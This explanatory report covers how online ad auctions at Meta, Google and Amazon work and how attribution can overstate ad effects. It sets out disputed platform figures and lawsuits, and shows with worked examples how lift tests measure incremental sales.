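# Independent auditing of AI advertising systems

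## What an advertising system is asked to do and who can check it

An online advertising system is software that picks which ad a person sees, sets what the advertiser pays for it and usually reports how well the ad worked. Google, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Amazon run the best known. Each of these companies owns the software, sells the advertising space and publishes the results, and *platform* below means a company that does all three. Independent auditing is when anyone other than the platform tries to find out whether the system does what the platform says. An auditor therefore has to know what people want the system to do, and they want it to do several things at once.

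### How an ad gets its place

An advertiser gives the system a goal, a budget, and the pictures, video and text that make up the ad. The advertiser chooses the goal from a menu. In Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for software developers, the options include link clicks, app installs and "offsite conversions", such as a sale on the advertiser's own website. Meta uses this choice to decide who gets the ad. If the advertiser picks app installs, Meta shows the ad to people its models predict are more likely to install the app.

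When a person runs a search or opens an app, an ad slot becomes available and the platform auctions it. The whole process, from the person's action to the appearance of the winning ad, typically takes less than a tenth of a second, according to the *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026) from the Media Rating Council, an American industry body that audits audience measurement. The auction determines who wins the slot (allocation) and what the winner pays (pricing). In one part of the trade, separate companies handle the buying and the selling and exchange messages in a common format. But the vast majority of auction spending now goes through what the Council calls *closed-loop* auctions, in which one platform runs every step and the bidders may know little about how it does so.

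Few advertisers bid by hand for each showing of an ad, or *impression*. Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads* describes how the system usually bids for the advertiser within the budget, offering more for impressions that look likely to produce the chosen result. Meta's dashboard then gives the advertiser statistics for judging the campaign. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the dashboard does not show the individual bids or the cost of reaching each user.

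Meta ranks the competing ads by a formula:

**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person shown the ad will do what the advertiser wants. The quality score reflects, among other things, how often people hide the ad and whether it uses clickbait. Instagram tells its users that the ad with the highest total wins, so an ad can lose even if it has the highest bid.

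In an invented example, two shoe shops compete for one ad slot, which goes to the higher total. Shop A bids $20 for a sale, the model predicts a 1 per cent chance of a sale, and the ad's quality score is worth 2 cents. Its total is $20 × 0.01 + $0.02, or 22 cents. Shop B bids $12, but the model predicts a 2 per cent chance of a sale and its quality score is worth 5 cents, so it wins with a total of 29 cents. If the model had wrongly predicted a 1 per cent chance for B as well, B's total would have been 17 cents. A small error in a prediction that neither shop can see would have given the slot to A, even though neither shop had changed its ad or bid.

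Imana and colleagues write that, in practice, Meta's machine learning controls all three terms, even the bid, and the advertiser sees none of them. An advertiser can state how much a result is worth, but Meta converts that amount into an "effective bid" that it calculates itself. Instagram adds that Meta may make further adjustments that affect who wins and at what price.

### Performance Max and Advantage+

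Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ take this furthest. Google quietly began testing Performance Max at the end of 2020. The advertiser gives it one budget and one goal, and Google's models spread the money across Google's channels, which in the United States now include the navigation app Waze. Amazon, Microsoft and the advertising company Criteo have their own versions, which AdExchanger's *More like Performance Min; Tick, Tock, Tick, Tock* lists along with a complaint that such products often do not disclose where the ads ran. Since then, according to Google's *Access new inventory and channel performance reporting in Performance Max campaigns*, every Performance Max campaign has come with a breakdown by channel, though Google still produces it.

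There are few reliable figures for these products' share of spending. Meta (2025) told investors in October 2025 that more than $60 billion a year was passing through its "completely end-to-end AI-powered ad tools". That was a little under 30 per cent of the company's revenue at the time, based on annualising the $51.2 billion that Meta (2026) gives for that quarter. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that advertising revenue alone reached $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The best figure for Performance Max is older and covers only online retailers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Responds To Comprehensive PMax Report* (2025) summarises a study of retailers' accounts by the analyst Mike Ryan, in which the product's share of costs peaked at just under 82 per cent in May 2024.

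Many advertisers seem untroubled by giving up control. AdExchanger quotes Ben Kruger, a ticket seller's marketing chief and a former Google employee, who does not much care where the ads run "as long as it's delivering profitable sales to us". This is reasonable if Kruger can tell whether the sales are profitable and whether the ads produced them.

### Three kinds of stated objective

A *stated objective* is a goal that someone has said the system should pursue. An advertising system has three kinds of stated objective, and it can meet one while failing another.

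The advertiser wants *incremental* purchases, which would not have happened without the ad. Platforms offer a slightly different goal, purchases by people who saw the ad. A model instructed to find likely buyers can do very well by finding people who already have the product in their basket. The platform then credits those sales to the ad under its attribution rule, so the reported results look good even though the shop has paid for customers it already had. *Google, Meta, and the long history of misaligned incentives in paid media*, a Search Engine Land opinion piece by Jay Stampfl, who runs an advertising agency, says two Google representatives told the agency to keep its client spending as long as half of revenue exceeded the cost of the ads. The client's gross margin was about 50 per cent. Suppose a client spends $100,000 and the platform credits the ads with $300,000 of sales. Under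 this rule, the client appears to gain $50,000. But if half of those sales would have happened anyway, the ads brought in $150,000 of revenue and $75,000 of margin, and the client lost $25,000. Stampfl also objects that the rule is based on totals, although each additional dollar of advertising tends to bring in less than the one before.

The law also sets objectives for advertising systems, whether or not advertisers share them. American law forbids discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit, and the European Union bars platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling. An advertiser can break the first rule by deliberately excluding a group, and Instagram says that Meta limits the audience categories open to advertisers in these fields. The harder problem is *delivery*, the system's choice of who within the advertiser's audience sees the ad. Imana and colleagues explain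 that delivery can skew by race or sex even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral, because the models predict that some groups will respond more than others. Suppose a landlord offers a flat to every adult in a city, and the ad reaches mostly white men. The people who never hear of the flat have no means of noticing, and the landlord, who has found a tenant, has no reason to complain. A teenager similarly has little means of noticing that browsing history influences which ads appear. Advertisers are therefore of almost no use in checking whether a system meets this sort of objective. Allegations of this kind, about housing ads, led to a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice.

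The remaining kind of requirement is the platform's own published rules, especially its rule for turning bids into prices. In a *first-price* auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a sensible bidder offers less than the slot is worth to it. In a *second-price* auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, so a bidder can safely bid close to full value. An advertiser who mistakes a first-price auction for a second-price one will consistently overpay.

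On 31 August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon over its ad auction pricing. The agency alleges that Amazon told advertisers for years that a winner pays one cent more than the next bidder, but from 2019 added an undisclosed "soft reserve price" to the result. The FTC says that by 2024, advertisers using Amazon's main search format were paying their own full bid about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in 2021. PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* recounts an exchange from the complaint in which an advertiser's chief executive asked the head of Amazon's ad business in February 2024 whether a $5 bid would cost $5 if rivals were bidding $1.50 to $2. The reply described a second-price auction and gave an example in which a $2 bid against a $1 rival costs $1.01. The executive then bid $5 on every keyword.

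Amazon acknowledges using soft reserves, which it describes as estimates of what a placement is really worth. It explains that a winner who bids more than the soft reserve pays the reserve, while a winner who bids less pays the bid. In the executive's auction, where the winning bid was $5, the click would cost $4.50 with a soft reserve of $4.50 and $5 with a soft reserve of $6. Under the one-cent rule, with equally relevant ads, it would have cost about $2.01.

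Amazon says nobody lost by this. It says that no advertiser ever pays more than its bid, that the average cost of a click stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, and that ranking ads by relevance as well as price saved advertisers over $8 billion. PPC Land criticises the last figure because it compares Amazon's auction with a hypothetical one that ranks by bid alone, whereas the FTC compares the price charged with the second price that the same auction had already calculated. Both calculations could be correct, but only the FTC's is relevant to whether Amazon followed its published rule. An advertiser can get good value from a system that has misled it about the price. The case has yet to be decided, and *FTC Unseals Details In Amazon Ads Auction Surcharge Suit* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that the agency was still unsealing details in November 2026. If the allegations are true, more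 than a million brands and sellers lost money. The FTC says shoppers did too because sellers largely passed the cost on, which Amazon disputes.

### Where the platform's interest parts from the advertiser's

Platforms benefit when advertising works. Advertisers who make money come back with larger budgets, and people who see ads they like put up with more of them. Amazon estimates that its preference for relevant ads over high bids will give advertisers at least 46 per cent more revenue per dollar of advertising in 2026. That is the company's own estimate, but an increase is plausible. Meta's formula also gives weight to the chance that an ad works.

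The interests of platforms and advertisers diverge over immediate spending and over how good the results look. In Search Engine Land, Stampfl, an agency founder, lists default settings that increase new advertisers' spending before they understand them, such as Google's practice of opting search campaigns into display ads on other sites. Stampfl also describes Google representatives switching on a product that the agency had declined. Spending rose without an increase in conversions, and Google kept the money, saying the campaign had stayed within its budget cap. Stampfl has also seen the count of conversions fall by more than half after removing people who saw an ad, never clicked it and bought later. An agency founder has an obvious stake in persuading clients not to leave everything to the platforms. Stampfl concedes that agencies have bad incentives of their own and credits Meta with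 becoming more open about incremental results. Still, the anecdotes all point toward more spending.

The need for repeat business pushes a platform to deliver good results only as far as advertisers can tell whether the results are good. An advertiser who judges by the dashboard will reward whichever platform's dashboard shows the most flattering results. This conflict of interest underlies the whole subject, and it exists even when everyone at the platform is honest.

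### The possible graders

The platform has by far the most information about its advertising system, because it holds the bids, the predictions, the prices and the record of who saw which ad. A result that it measures and publishes about its own system is a *self-report*.

An advertiser knows what it spent and sold, so it can spot a sudden change. In December 2021, according to PPC Land's reading of the complaint, Amazon's auction team lifted a limit on its surcharges, and within days more than twenty agencies and advertisers had protested. Some suspected that Amazon was running something close to a first-price auction. Amazon's staff drafted a reply blaming holiday shopping patterns. The advertisers could not establish the cause, because Amazon does not itemise charges by click and its automatic bidding can leave an advertiser unaware of what it bid. The economist William Vickrey, whose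 1961 paper set out the theory of second-price auctions, had foreseen this difficulty and recommended showing the winner the runner-up's bid.

A hired measurement firm has expertise and some independence, but it often depends on data that the platform agrees to release. An accrediting body, such as the Media Rating Council, checks a service or an auction against a published standard, but only if the company volunteers. A court or regulator may approve a reviewer to check that a company is following a settlement. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, is the reviewer under the housing settlement. Imana and colleagues report that Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent.

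The last group is researchers with no contract, such as Imana and colleagues. They bought ads on Meta as any customer could and compared the system's inputs with its outputs, which is called a *black-box test*. They were independent of Meta but had no access to its internal data. A public agency with legal powers can have both independence and access, but this happens rarely and late. Amazon says the FTC reviewed about 1.5 million pages, and by then the conduct it alleges had gone on for seven years.

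People in the field call nearly all of these graders "third-party", which hides the most important difference between them. The Media Rating Council uses the term for commercial measurement vendors. Imana and colleagues use it for Guidehouse, which Meta pays, and Search Engine Roundtable uses it for Ryan's study, which was written outside Google. "External" is no better, because Imana and colleagues use it for both Guidehouse's review and their own.

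From here on, this report uses two narrower terms. A *commissioned audit* is done by a separate firm that the audited company chooses or pays. Guidehouse's review counts as one, even though the government can veto the choice of firm. An *outside audit* is done by someone who has no contract with the audited company and no privileged access to its system. A measurement firm that works for the advertiser and uses data the platform has agreed to share fits neither definition, and its findings raise the separate question of who supplied the data.

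## How platforms measure their own results

Platforms measure sales from their ads using *attribution*, a rule that credits a purchase to an ad the buyer saw or clicked earlier. A credited sale may not be incremental, because the buyer might have made the purchase without the ad. A platform can therefore apply its rule without error and still badly mislead the advertiser about how many sales the ads caused.

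### From the ad to the credited sale

Suppose Instagram shows someone a shop's ad for a lamp. Meta records which account saw it, when, and whether the person clicked. If that person later buys the lamp on the shop's website, Meta learns of the purchase through the Meta Pixel, code that the shop has added to its pages to report events such as purchases and sign-ups. Many shops also send the same events from their own servers. Digital Matters' *Meta Pixel Now Measures Conversions on the Customer's Device by Default* (2026) explains that shops using both methods have to confirm that duplicates are removed. Otherwise, one purchase may be counted twice.

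Meta must then work out whether a record of an ad and a record of a purchase belong to the same person. Google does the equivalent with cookies (small files that websites leave in a browser) and other identifiers, according to Google's *Your guide to conversion modeling*.

If the records match, the platform applies a time limit, or *window*. By default, Meta credits an ad for a purchase made within seven days of a click or one day of a view without a click, according to Jon Loomer's *Here's how ads get credit for a conversion*. Google's *About conversion windows* lists defaults of 30 days after a click, three days after someone engages with a video ad and one day after a view. A sale eight days after a click therefore counts under Google's default but not under Meta's. The advertiser can change the window, and lengthening it can only add sales to the report. Since August 2026, Google Analytics,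 the company's tool for measuring website traffic, has accepted any whole number of days from 1 to 90 for clicks, as PPC Land's *Google Analytics drops the fixed 3 day engaged view conversion window* (2026) reports.

Platforms also change the rules for counting sales. Cutlip (2025) told developers in *Ads Insights API Metric Availability Updates* that from 12 January 2026 Meta would stop offering attribution windows of seven and 28 days after a view. In March 2026 Meta changed its definition of a click. Until then, according to PPC Land's *Meta rewrites click attribution rules finally aligning with Google Analytics* (2026), a person who liked an ad on Monday and bought the product on Thursday could be reported as a click-through sale without having followed the link. Meta now reserves that label for sales to people who click through to the advertiser. It moved sales that follow likes, shares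 and saves into a category called "engage-through", and cut the viewing time that qualifies a video ad for that category from ten seconds to five. These changes lower the count of click-through sales and raise the count of engage-through sales, even when purchases stay the same.

Often the platform cannot match a click to a purchase. Safari and Firefox block some cookies, Apple makes apps ask permission before using certain tracking data, and some people refuse consent. Google's *About modeled online conversions* explains that in most of these cases Google knows about both the click and the purchase but lacks the link between them, so it estimates the link. It sorts the clicks it can trace into groups by time, place, browser and so on, and works out how often the clicks in each group lead to a purchase. Then it sorts the untraceable clicks into the same groups and uses the known rates to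 assign purchases to them. Suppose 1,000 traceable morning clicks in France led to 30 purchases, a rate of 3 per cent. If another 500 morning clicks there were untraceable, Google would expect them to account for about 15 of the shop's unmatched purchases. It adds these estimated purchases to the same column as the purchases it observed.

Google tests its models by hiding some known links between ads and purchases, estimating them and comparing the answers. It leaves out modelled purchases where it has too little data, and says it tries to avoid systematic over-reporting. These precautions are sensible, but the test uses people whom Google can trace, and people who refuse cookies may shop differently. Google concedes that accuracy depends on how representative the traceable people are. Even a perfect score would only show that Google had matched purchases to the right ads, not that the ads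 had caused the purchases. Google's page conflates the two, describing the models in one place as predicting "attributed conversions" and in another as finding conversions that occurred "as a result of ad interactions".

The last step is to divide the credit for a purchase when the buyer has encountered several ads. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods. One gives all the credit to the last ad the buyer interacted with, and the other uses a statistical model to divide it among the ads on the buyer's recorded path.

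### Two claims on one sale

Two advertising platforms can each claim the full value of the same sale, because neither can see clicks on the other's ads. Suppose a shopper clicks an Instagram ad for a $100 pair of shoes on Monday, then clicks a Google ad and buys the shoes on Thursday. Meta counts the sale because the shopper clicked its ad within the previous seven days, and Google counts it because the shopper clicked its ad within the previous 30. Both companies have applied their rules correctly, but together they report $200 in sales when the shop took $100.

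A shop can detect some double counting on its own by comparing the platforms' reports with its order records. If Meta reports 700 sales and Google reports 600 in a month with 1,000 orders, both platforms have counted at least 300 of the same orders. The shop cannot tell from those totals which platform's ads led to those orders, or whether either platform's did.

### Learning from credited purchases

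Attribution affects how platforms deliver ads as well as how they report results. PPC Land points out that Meta's delivery system uses reported conversions as training signals, and Jon Loomer's *This is a deep dive into Meta's Attribution Setting* adds that Meta aims ads at the people most likely to convert within the chosen window. Google's automated bidding also aims for conversions within the window the advertiser picks, and Google includes modelled purchases in the data the bidding uses.

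In this invented example, a platform shows a shoe ad to everyone in two groups of 1,000 people. People in the first group already have the shoes in their basket, and 100 of them will buy with or without the ad. In the second group, 10 people would buy without the ad, but 40 will buy if they see it. If the platform credits the ad with every purchase that follows, it will count 100 purchases in the first group and 40 in the second, although the ad caused none of the first group's purchases and 30 of the second's. A model trained on these results will predict a 10 per cent chance of a sale in the first group and 4 per cent in the second. Meta's auction formula multiplies that prediction by the bid, so the ad will win more often for people in the first group, who were already more likely to buy.

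A platform can overstate the effect of its ads without anyone intending it. The model predicts purchases accurately, but its training data do not distinguish purchases an ad caused from those that merely followed it. Better predictions can increase the overstatement by helping the system find people who were already ready to buy more reliably.

Meta has acknowledged the problem, and in June 2025 it began offering "incremental attribution", a setting that optimizes ads for purchases they are likely to cause. PPC Land cites testing data in which campaigns using the setting produced on average 46 per cent more incremental conversions than standard campaigns.

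Observers disagree about how much a change in reporting affects ad delivery. An advertising executive in Digiday's *Meta's measurement and attribution updates are welcomed, but not ground-breaking* said that Meta's new definition of a click would not affect how it delivers or optimises ads. PPC Land expected the mix of training signals to change and advised advertisers to watch their costs.

### A return of 4 that is really 1

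Suppose a shop spends $50,000 on ads, and the platform credits the ads with 2,000 purchases of $100 each. That is $200,000 of revenue, a return on ad spend of 4. If 1,500 of the buyers would have bought anyway, the ads added 500 purchases, worth $50,000, and the incremental return is 1. Each additional purchase cost the shop $100 in advertising, not the $25 calculated from the platform's count.

At a gross margin of 50 per cent, the shop has lost $25,000. To break even, the ads would have had to cause 1,000 of the 2,000 purchases. The dashboard would look the same whether the shop lost money or broke even, because the logs don't record which purchases would have happened without the ads. Counting those purchases requires an experiment that withholds the ads from some people.

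Three buyers in four may seem an extreme assumption, but Li and colleagues, who work at TikTok, published similar proportions in June 2026. They studied new users gained each day, not purchases, and TikTok appears in the paper as a buyer: it was paying to attract people and wanted to know which spending to cut. The team compared attribution with 18 rounds of experiments on whole advertising channels, in up to eight markets. For each channel they calculated the share of credited users who would have come anyway:

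**non-incremental share = 1 − (users added by the ads ÷ users credited to the ads)**

For the shop this would be 1 − 500/2,000, or 75 per cent. The paper gives detailed results for eight cases, covering two markets, two channels and two rounds of experiments. Attribution overstated the number of added users by 179 to 334 per cent, which means that 64 to 77 per cent of the credited users would have arrived without the ads. The shop's 2,000 credited purchases overstate its 500 added ones by 300 per cent, which is within the same range.

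TikTok could not run experiments on every channel every day, so the team used the results it had to train a fairly simple statistical model. The model estimates each day's added users from the season, the intensity of the advertising and signs of how many people would have joined anyway. The team tested each version against later experiments not used in training. In all eight detailed cases the corrected figure fell within 10 per cent of the experimental one, and across the 18 rounds the correction removed 91 per cent of the error. After TikTok moved its budgets in response, the non-incremental share fell by about 15 percentage points. The paper gives no comparison group for this fall, so other changes may have contributed.

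The 75 per cent figure is not a reliable guide for advertisers in general. TikTok chose which eight cases to publish and kept the full range of errors confidential. It is also a famous product that many people would join without advertising, whereas a new, unknown shop has fewer such customers who could be wrongly credited to its ads.

Attribution can also undercount. The default rules give an ad no credit when someone sees a lamp on Instagram, does not click, and types in the shop's address two weeks later. Li and colleagues accept that ads can add more users than attribution credits, and treat such cases as a warning that the records are incomplete. Meta argues that these cases are common in its own business. Its "Suite of Truth" paper, which covers 307 studies and 54 advertisers, reports that rules-based attribution undervalues its ads by a median of 31 per cent, according to Rijo (2026),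 in *Meta Pixel counts more sales from Nov 12*. Attribution can overcount for some advertisers and rules and undercount for others, and an advertiser cannot tell from a dashboard which kind of error it contains.

### The change of 12 November 2026

Meta's belief that its reports miss sales helps explain the setting "Measure conversions on customer devices", which took effect on 12 November 2026. It moves part of the work of matching ads to purchases onto the shopper's phone or computer, which may hold records of both. The setting is on unless the advertiser turns it off, and it needs no new code (Rijo, 2026, *Meta Pixel will count more conversions from Nov 12*). The shopper's email address and device details stay on the device, and Meta receives only confirmation of a purchase and the name of the campaign to credit.

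The setting covers fewer sales than its default suggests. Digital Matters, citing Meta's help pages, reports that it works only if the shop has the Pixel directly on its page and requires customers to log in with an email address or phone number. The setting does not apply to people in the European Union or the United Kingdom. Meta has not changed the time windows or the rules for dividing credit.

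In the $50,000 example, if the setting recovered another 200 purchases, the reported return would rise from 4 to 4.4 even though the shop had received no more orders. Some recovered purchases will have resulted from advertising that Meta had been unable to link to them. The new count may well be a more accurate record of who bought after seeing an ad, but it does no more to show whether the ad caused the purchase. The evidence for each new match also stays on a customer's device, where neither the shop nor an auditor can inspect it, and Digital Matters found that Meta had published no technical detail of how the matching works.

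Meta has not said whether the recovered sales also feed its bidding. The answer could affect what advertisers pay, because Meta advises that a group of ads needs about 50 conversions a week to get through the system's initial learning phase. Rijo, citing Meta's guidance, reports that groups below that number cost 28 per cent more per purchase. Yiqi Wu, chief executive of the tracking firm Aimerce, complained that the change came just before Black Friday but advised against switching it off automatically. Wu suggested tracking the ratio of Meta's count to the shop's orders over time. This is inexpensive and would at least reveal a sudden jump.

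Few large advertisers seem ready to do without the platforms' figures. In a survey of 121 American marketing executives by the consultancy Winterberry Group in July and August 2026, 93 per cent said they used platforms' own reporting and 74 per cent wanted outside help with measurement (Rijo, 2026, *Only 9% of brands say they excel at unified measurement, Winterberry finds*). Lifesight, which sells such help, paid for the work, holds the copyright and has a chapter about its own product in the report. Winterberry does not explain how it recruited the executives, and even a random sample of 121 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on a result near 50 per cent. The 93 per cent result would still be high after allowing for considerable error, but it does not show whether executives trust the reporting they use.

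### Three disputed figures

Advertisers and a former employee have also accused Meta of publishing figures that were wrong even by the stated rules for calculating them, and the company has admitted this in one case.

In September 2016 Facebook (now Meta) admitted that it had overstated the average time people spent watching video ads. It had divided the total viewing time by only the number of people who watched for at least three seconds. Suppose 1,000 people start a video, 600 of them watch for at least three seconds, and the total viewing time is 6,000 seconds. The true average is six seconds, but Facebook's method gives ten. Facebook disclosed the error itself in a notice to advertisers, and the press then publicized it. The company said the mistake had not affected what advertisers paid. Fortune's *Facebook Pledges More Transparency About Video Ads* (2016) reports that two months later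 the company started a blog, Metrics FYI, where it would publish updates and corrections itself.

Advertisers sued over the video error, alleging that Facebook had known of it for more than a year and that the overstatement was much larger than the company had admitted. Facebook denied this and settled in 2019 for $40 million without conceding wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *Ad tech's most reliable numbers this week had to be pried out*, argues that litigation now produces the most trustworthy figures because a company cannot quietly restate them afterwards, but admits that a settlement can end a case without establishing anything. The video suit, for example, ended without a ruling on when Facebook knew of the error.

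The second dispute concerns "potential reach", Facebook's estimate, shown to advertisers before they bought an ad, of how many people they might reach. In 2017 Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research, noticed that Facebook was telling advertisers they could reach 41 million Americans aged 18 to 24, although census data showed only about 31 million people in that age group. Wieser could check the estimate without access to Facebook's systems because there was public data to compare it with, which is rare for platform figures. Facebook replied that it had never designed its estimates to match census data. In 2018 advertisers began a class action, now called *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms*, alleging that the company counted accounts, including duplicates and fakes, as people. Court documents unsealed in 2021 included a message in which a product manager called the resulting income "revenue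 we should have never made". Facebook said that the advertisers had picked the documents selectively.

Meta also argues that potential reach was a free planning estimate that did not affect what advertisers were charged, and that advertisers differed too much in what they saw and relied on to sue as a group. An appeals court rejected the second argument in March 2024, by two votes to one, and let the advertisers seek damages together. The Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in January 2025, so the class could take its claim to trial. Neither court decided whether the estimates had deceived anyone.

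The third accusation came from Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager for Shops ads, which promote products sold through Meta's own shopping pages. He filed a complaint with an employment tribunal in London on 20 August 2025. PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads* (2025) summarises documents seen by the trade magazine Adweek. Purkayastha alleges that Meta's data scientists found in early 2024 that the reported return on these ads was 17 to 19 per cent too high, because Meta had counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue. For example, if a customer pays $118 for a $100 lamp, counting the $18 of shipping and tax raises the reported return by 18 per cent. The complaint adds that Meta's other ads leave such charges out, as do Google and Amazon, according to AdExchanger's *Meta's Latest Whistleblower Report; It's QVC, But A Nightmare Dystopia*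 (2025). If so, advertisers could not have directly compared the reported return on Shops ads with the returns on those alternatives.

Purkayastha also alleges that Meta subsidised the bids of Shops ads without telling advertisers. Such a subsidy would let the ads win placements that the advertiser's own money could not have bought, making Shops ads look more efficient than they were.

Storyboard18's *Whistleblower claims Meta inflated Shops Ads performance* (2025) reports that Meta calls the allegations without merit and is defending the case. Mumbrella's *'A crack in the wall'* quotes Meta telling reporters that it had full confidence in its performance reviews, a reply that concerns the employee's departure more than how Meta calculated advertisers' returns. *Former employee accuses Meta of misleading advertisers*, a brief account on the investor site TipRanks, reports that a judge said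 the case could have merit but declined to restore Purkayastha's job before a full hearing. The tribunal must decide how Meta treated an employee, and it could do so without ruling on how Meta should have calculated the return. Any advertiser could have compared its own receipts with Meta's revenue figure and perhaps noticed the shipping and tax, but nobody outside Meta could have seen the alleged subsidy.

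### The case for self-reporting

Platforms have a serious case for measuring their own results, partly because they hold records that no one else has. Google argues that its many signed-in users and the many websites carrying its code let it check its models against far more behaviour than any outsider could see.

Self-reports are also fast and cost the advertiser nothing extra. Li and colleagues document how wrong attribution can be, but they still base their system on it because it arrives daily and covers every campaign. Their experiments were slow, expensive and available for only some channels and periods. For example, a shop that needs to know this afternoon whether a broken link has stopped its sales should check the dashboard.

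Platforms also have commercial reasons to want advertisers to believe them. Shamsul Chowdhury, who runs paid media at the agency Zeno Group, told Digiday that advertisers had hesitated to give Meta more money because they thought it over-reported its results. Chowdhury said it would be "a huge win for Meta" to beat Google on the same measure. Such doubts give Meta a motive to use the stricter definition of a click, which it introduced knowing that some advertisers' reported results would fall. Meta also recommends that advertisers ask what their ads caused, and calls experiments the best way to find out, though the experiment it promotes is its own product. But this motive, like the need for repeat business, gives platforms a reason to correct only the errors that advertisers suspect. It is weaker than an arrangement in which truthful reporting always earned the platform the most money.

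Rijo judges that most of what platforms publish is probably accurate, if incomplete, and that the problem is that others can test little of it. Accurate logs are most of what an advertiser needs to track spending, clicks and views. But they cannot show whether advertising pays, because even a complete log does not record what the buyer would have done without the ad.

The exaggeration varies, so the shop in the example can't correct for it by dividing every reported return by four. In the eight cases that Li and colleagues published, the right divisor ranged from 2.8 to 4.3, and it differed between channels and from one round of experiments to the next. It also changes whenever the platform changes how it counts, so a shop that had worked out its divisor in October 2026 might have needed a new one after 12 November.

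## Checking results with controlled experiments

An advertiser can estimate what people would have bought without its ads by withholding the ads from a randomly chosen group, called a *holdout*, and comparing that group's purchases with everyone else's. The industry calls this experiment a *lift test*.

Comparing people who happened to see an ad with people who did not costs less than running an experiment, but the two groups usually differ in other ways too. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) gives an invented case in which 0.9 per cent of the people who saw a jeweller's ads without clicking made a purchase, against 0.02 per cent of the people who never saw them. This gap does not show that the ads worked, because the platform's software had been sending them to women. Almost everyone who missed the ads was a man, and men seldom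 buy this jewellery. Assigning people to the two groups at random avoids this problem. If the groups are large enough, men, women, loyal customers and strangers will be spread almost evenly between them, as will traits that nobody has thought to measure.

### The shop runs a lift test

The shop in the earlier example spent $50,000, and the platform credited its ads with 2,000 purchases of $100 each. Suppose the shop was advertising to 1,000,000 people and the platform kept the ads from a random 100,000 of them. Those 100,000 people make 500 purchases, or one for every 200 people. At that rate, the other 900,000 would have made 4,500 purchases without any ads. They make 5,000, so the best estimate is that the ads caused 500. *Lift* expresses this as a share of what would have happened anyway:

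**lift = (purchases made − purchases expected without ads) ÷ purchases expected without ads**

The shop's lift is 500 ÷ 4,500, or 11 per cent. The 500 incremental purchases brought in $50,000, which is an incremental return of 1, compared with the return of 4 shown on the dashboard.

Many of the 900,000 people never saw the ad, because they did not open the app or because another advertiser won the auction. The test still includes them, because random assignment made only the full groups comparable. Analysts can adjust for this afterwards. If 600,000 people saw the ad and made 3,800 purchases, all 500 incremental purchases must have come from them. They would have made the other 3,300 without the ad, so the lift among people who saw it is 15 per cent.

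### How chance blurs the answer

The holdout's 500 purchases are partly due to chance, and another random 100,000 people might have made 480 or 530. For rare events such as purchases, the typical size of this variation (the standard error) is about the square root of the count, here 22. The shop multiplies the holdout's purchases by nine to estimate what the other 900,000 people would have done, which also multiplies the error by nine, to about 201. The 5,000 purchases in the large group add an error of about 71. The combined error is √(201² + 71²), or about 213 purchases.

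A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from about 83 to 917 incremental purchases, which corresponds to an incremental return of about 0.2 to 1.8. If the shop repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true figure.

The result is imprecise, but it shows that the ads lost money. At a gross margin of 50 per cent, the shop needs an incremental return of 2 to break even, and the whole interval lies below that. The loss could be anywhere from $4,000 to $46,000. A shop with a margin of 80 per cent would break even at a return of 1.25, which lies within the interval, so it could not tell from the same experiment whether to go on advertising.

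Most of the uncertainty comes from the small holdout. If the shop had withheld the ads from half of its audience, the margin of error on the 500 purchases would have fallen from 417 to about 256. But it would also have withheld them from 400,000 more people, some of whom would have bought because of the ads. A larger audience would also reduce the margin of error, but halving it takes four times as many people.

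Real advertisers face the same difficulty. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on ads. The median confidence interval for return on investment (profit after the cost of the ads, as a percentage of that cost) was more than 100 percentage points wide. The shop's interval for return on investment runs from −92 to −8 per cent, so the invented test is a little more precise than the typical real one.

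Returns to advertising are hard to measure because an ad can be profitable while raising average sales only slightly, and spending varies enormously from person to person. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier draft by Lewis and Rao, works through a typical retail campaign costing 14 cents per person. To earn a 25 per cent return at a 50 per cent margin, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales over the period are $7 per person, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. An experiment on 2 million people, split evenly, would distinguish this campaign from one with no effect about 95 per cent of the time. With 200,000 people, it would miss the effect 74 per cent of the time. Distinguishing a 15 per cent return from a −5 per cent return would typically take hundreds of millions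 of *person-weeks* (one person observed for one week).

Lewis and Rao caution that these figures may not apply to small firms or new products. But for the large advertisers they studied, a single lift test can show that a campaign did very badly or very well, and often provides little information about results in between.

### Replacing the holdout with statistics

Many advertisers would rather not give up sales to a holdout, and measurement firms offer to estimate lift without one. They start with people who saw the ad and people who did not, then try to adjust for every other difference between them. The 2013 draft gives a reason to expect trouble. The share of the variation in individual sales that the 35-cent campaign explains is

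**¼ × (0.35 ÷ 75)² = 0.0000054**

or about five parts in a million. An analyst who overlooks any difference between the groups that matters even that much will get the wrong answer.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough*, tested such adjustments on 663 large experiments at Facebook. They set each holdout aside, tried to estimate the ads' effect by comparing people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't, and checked the estimate against the experiment's result. They had over 5,000 pieces of information about each user. These included age, interests, recent ad clicks, up to a month of earlier purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the person was to respond, according to the paper's 2022 draft. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered about 7.4 million people. In the median test group, 23 per cent of people never saw the ad.

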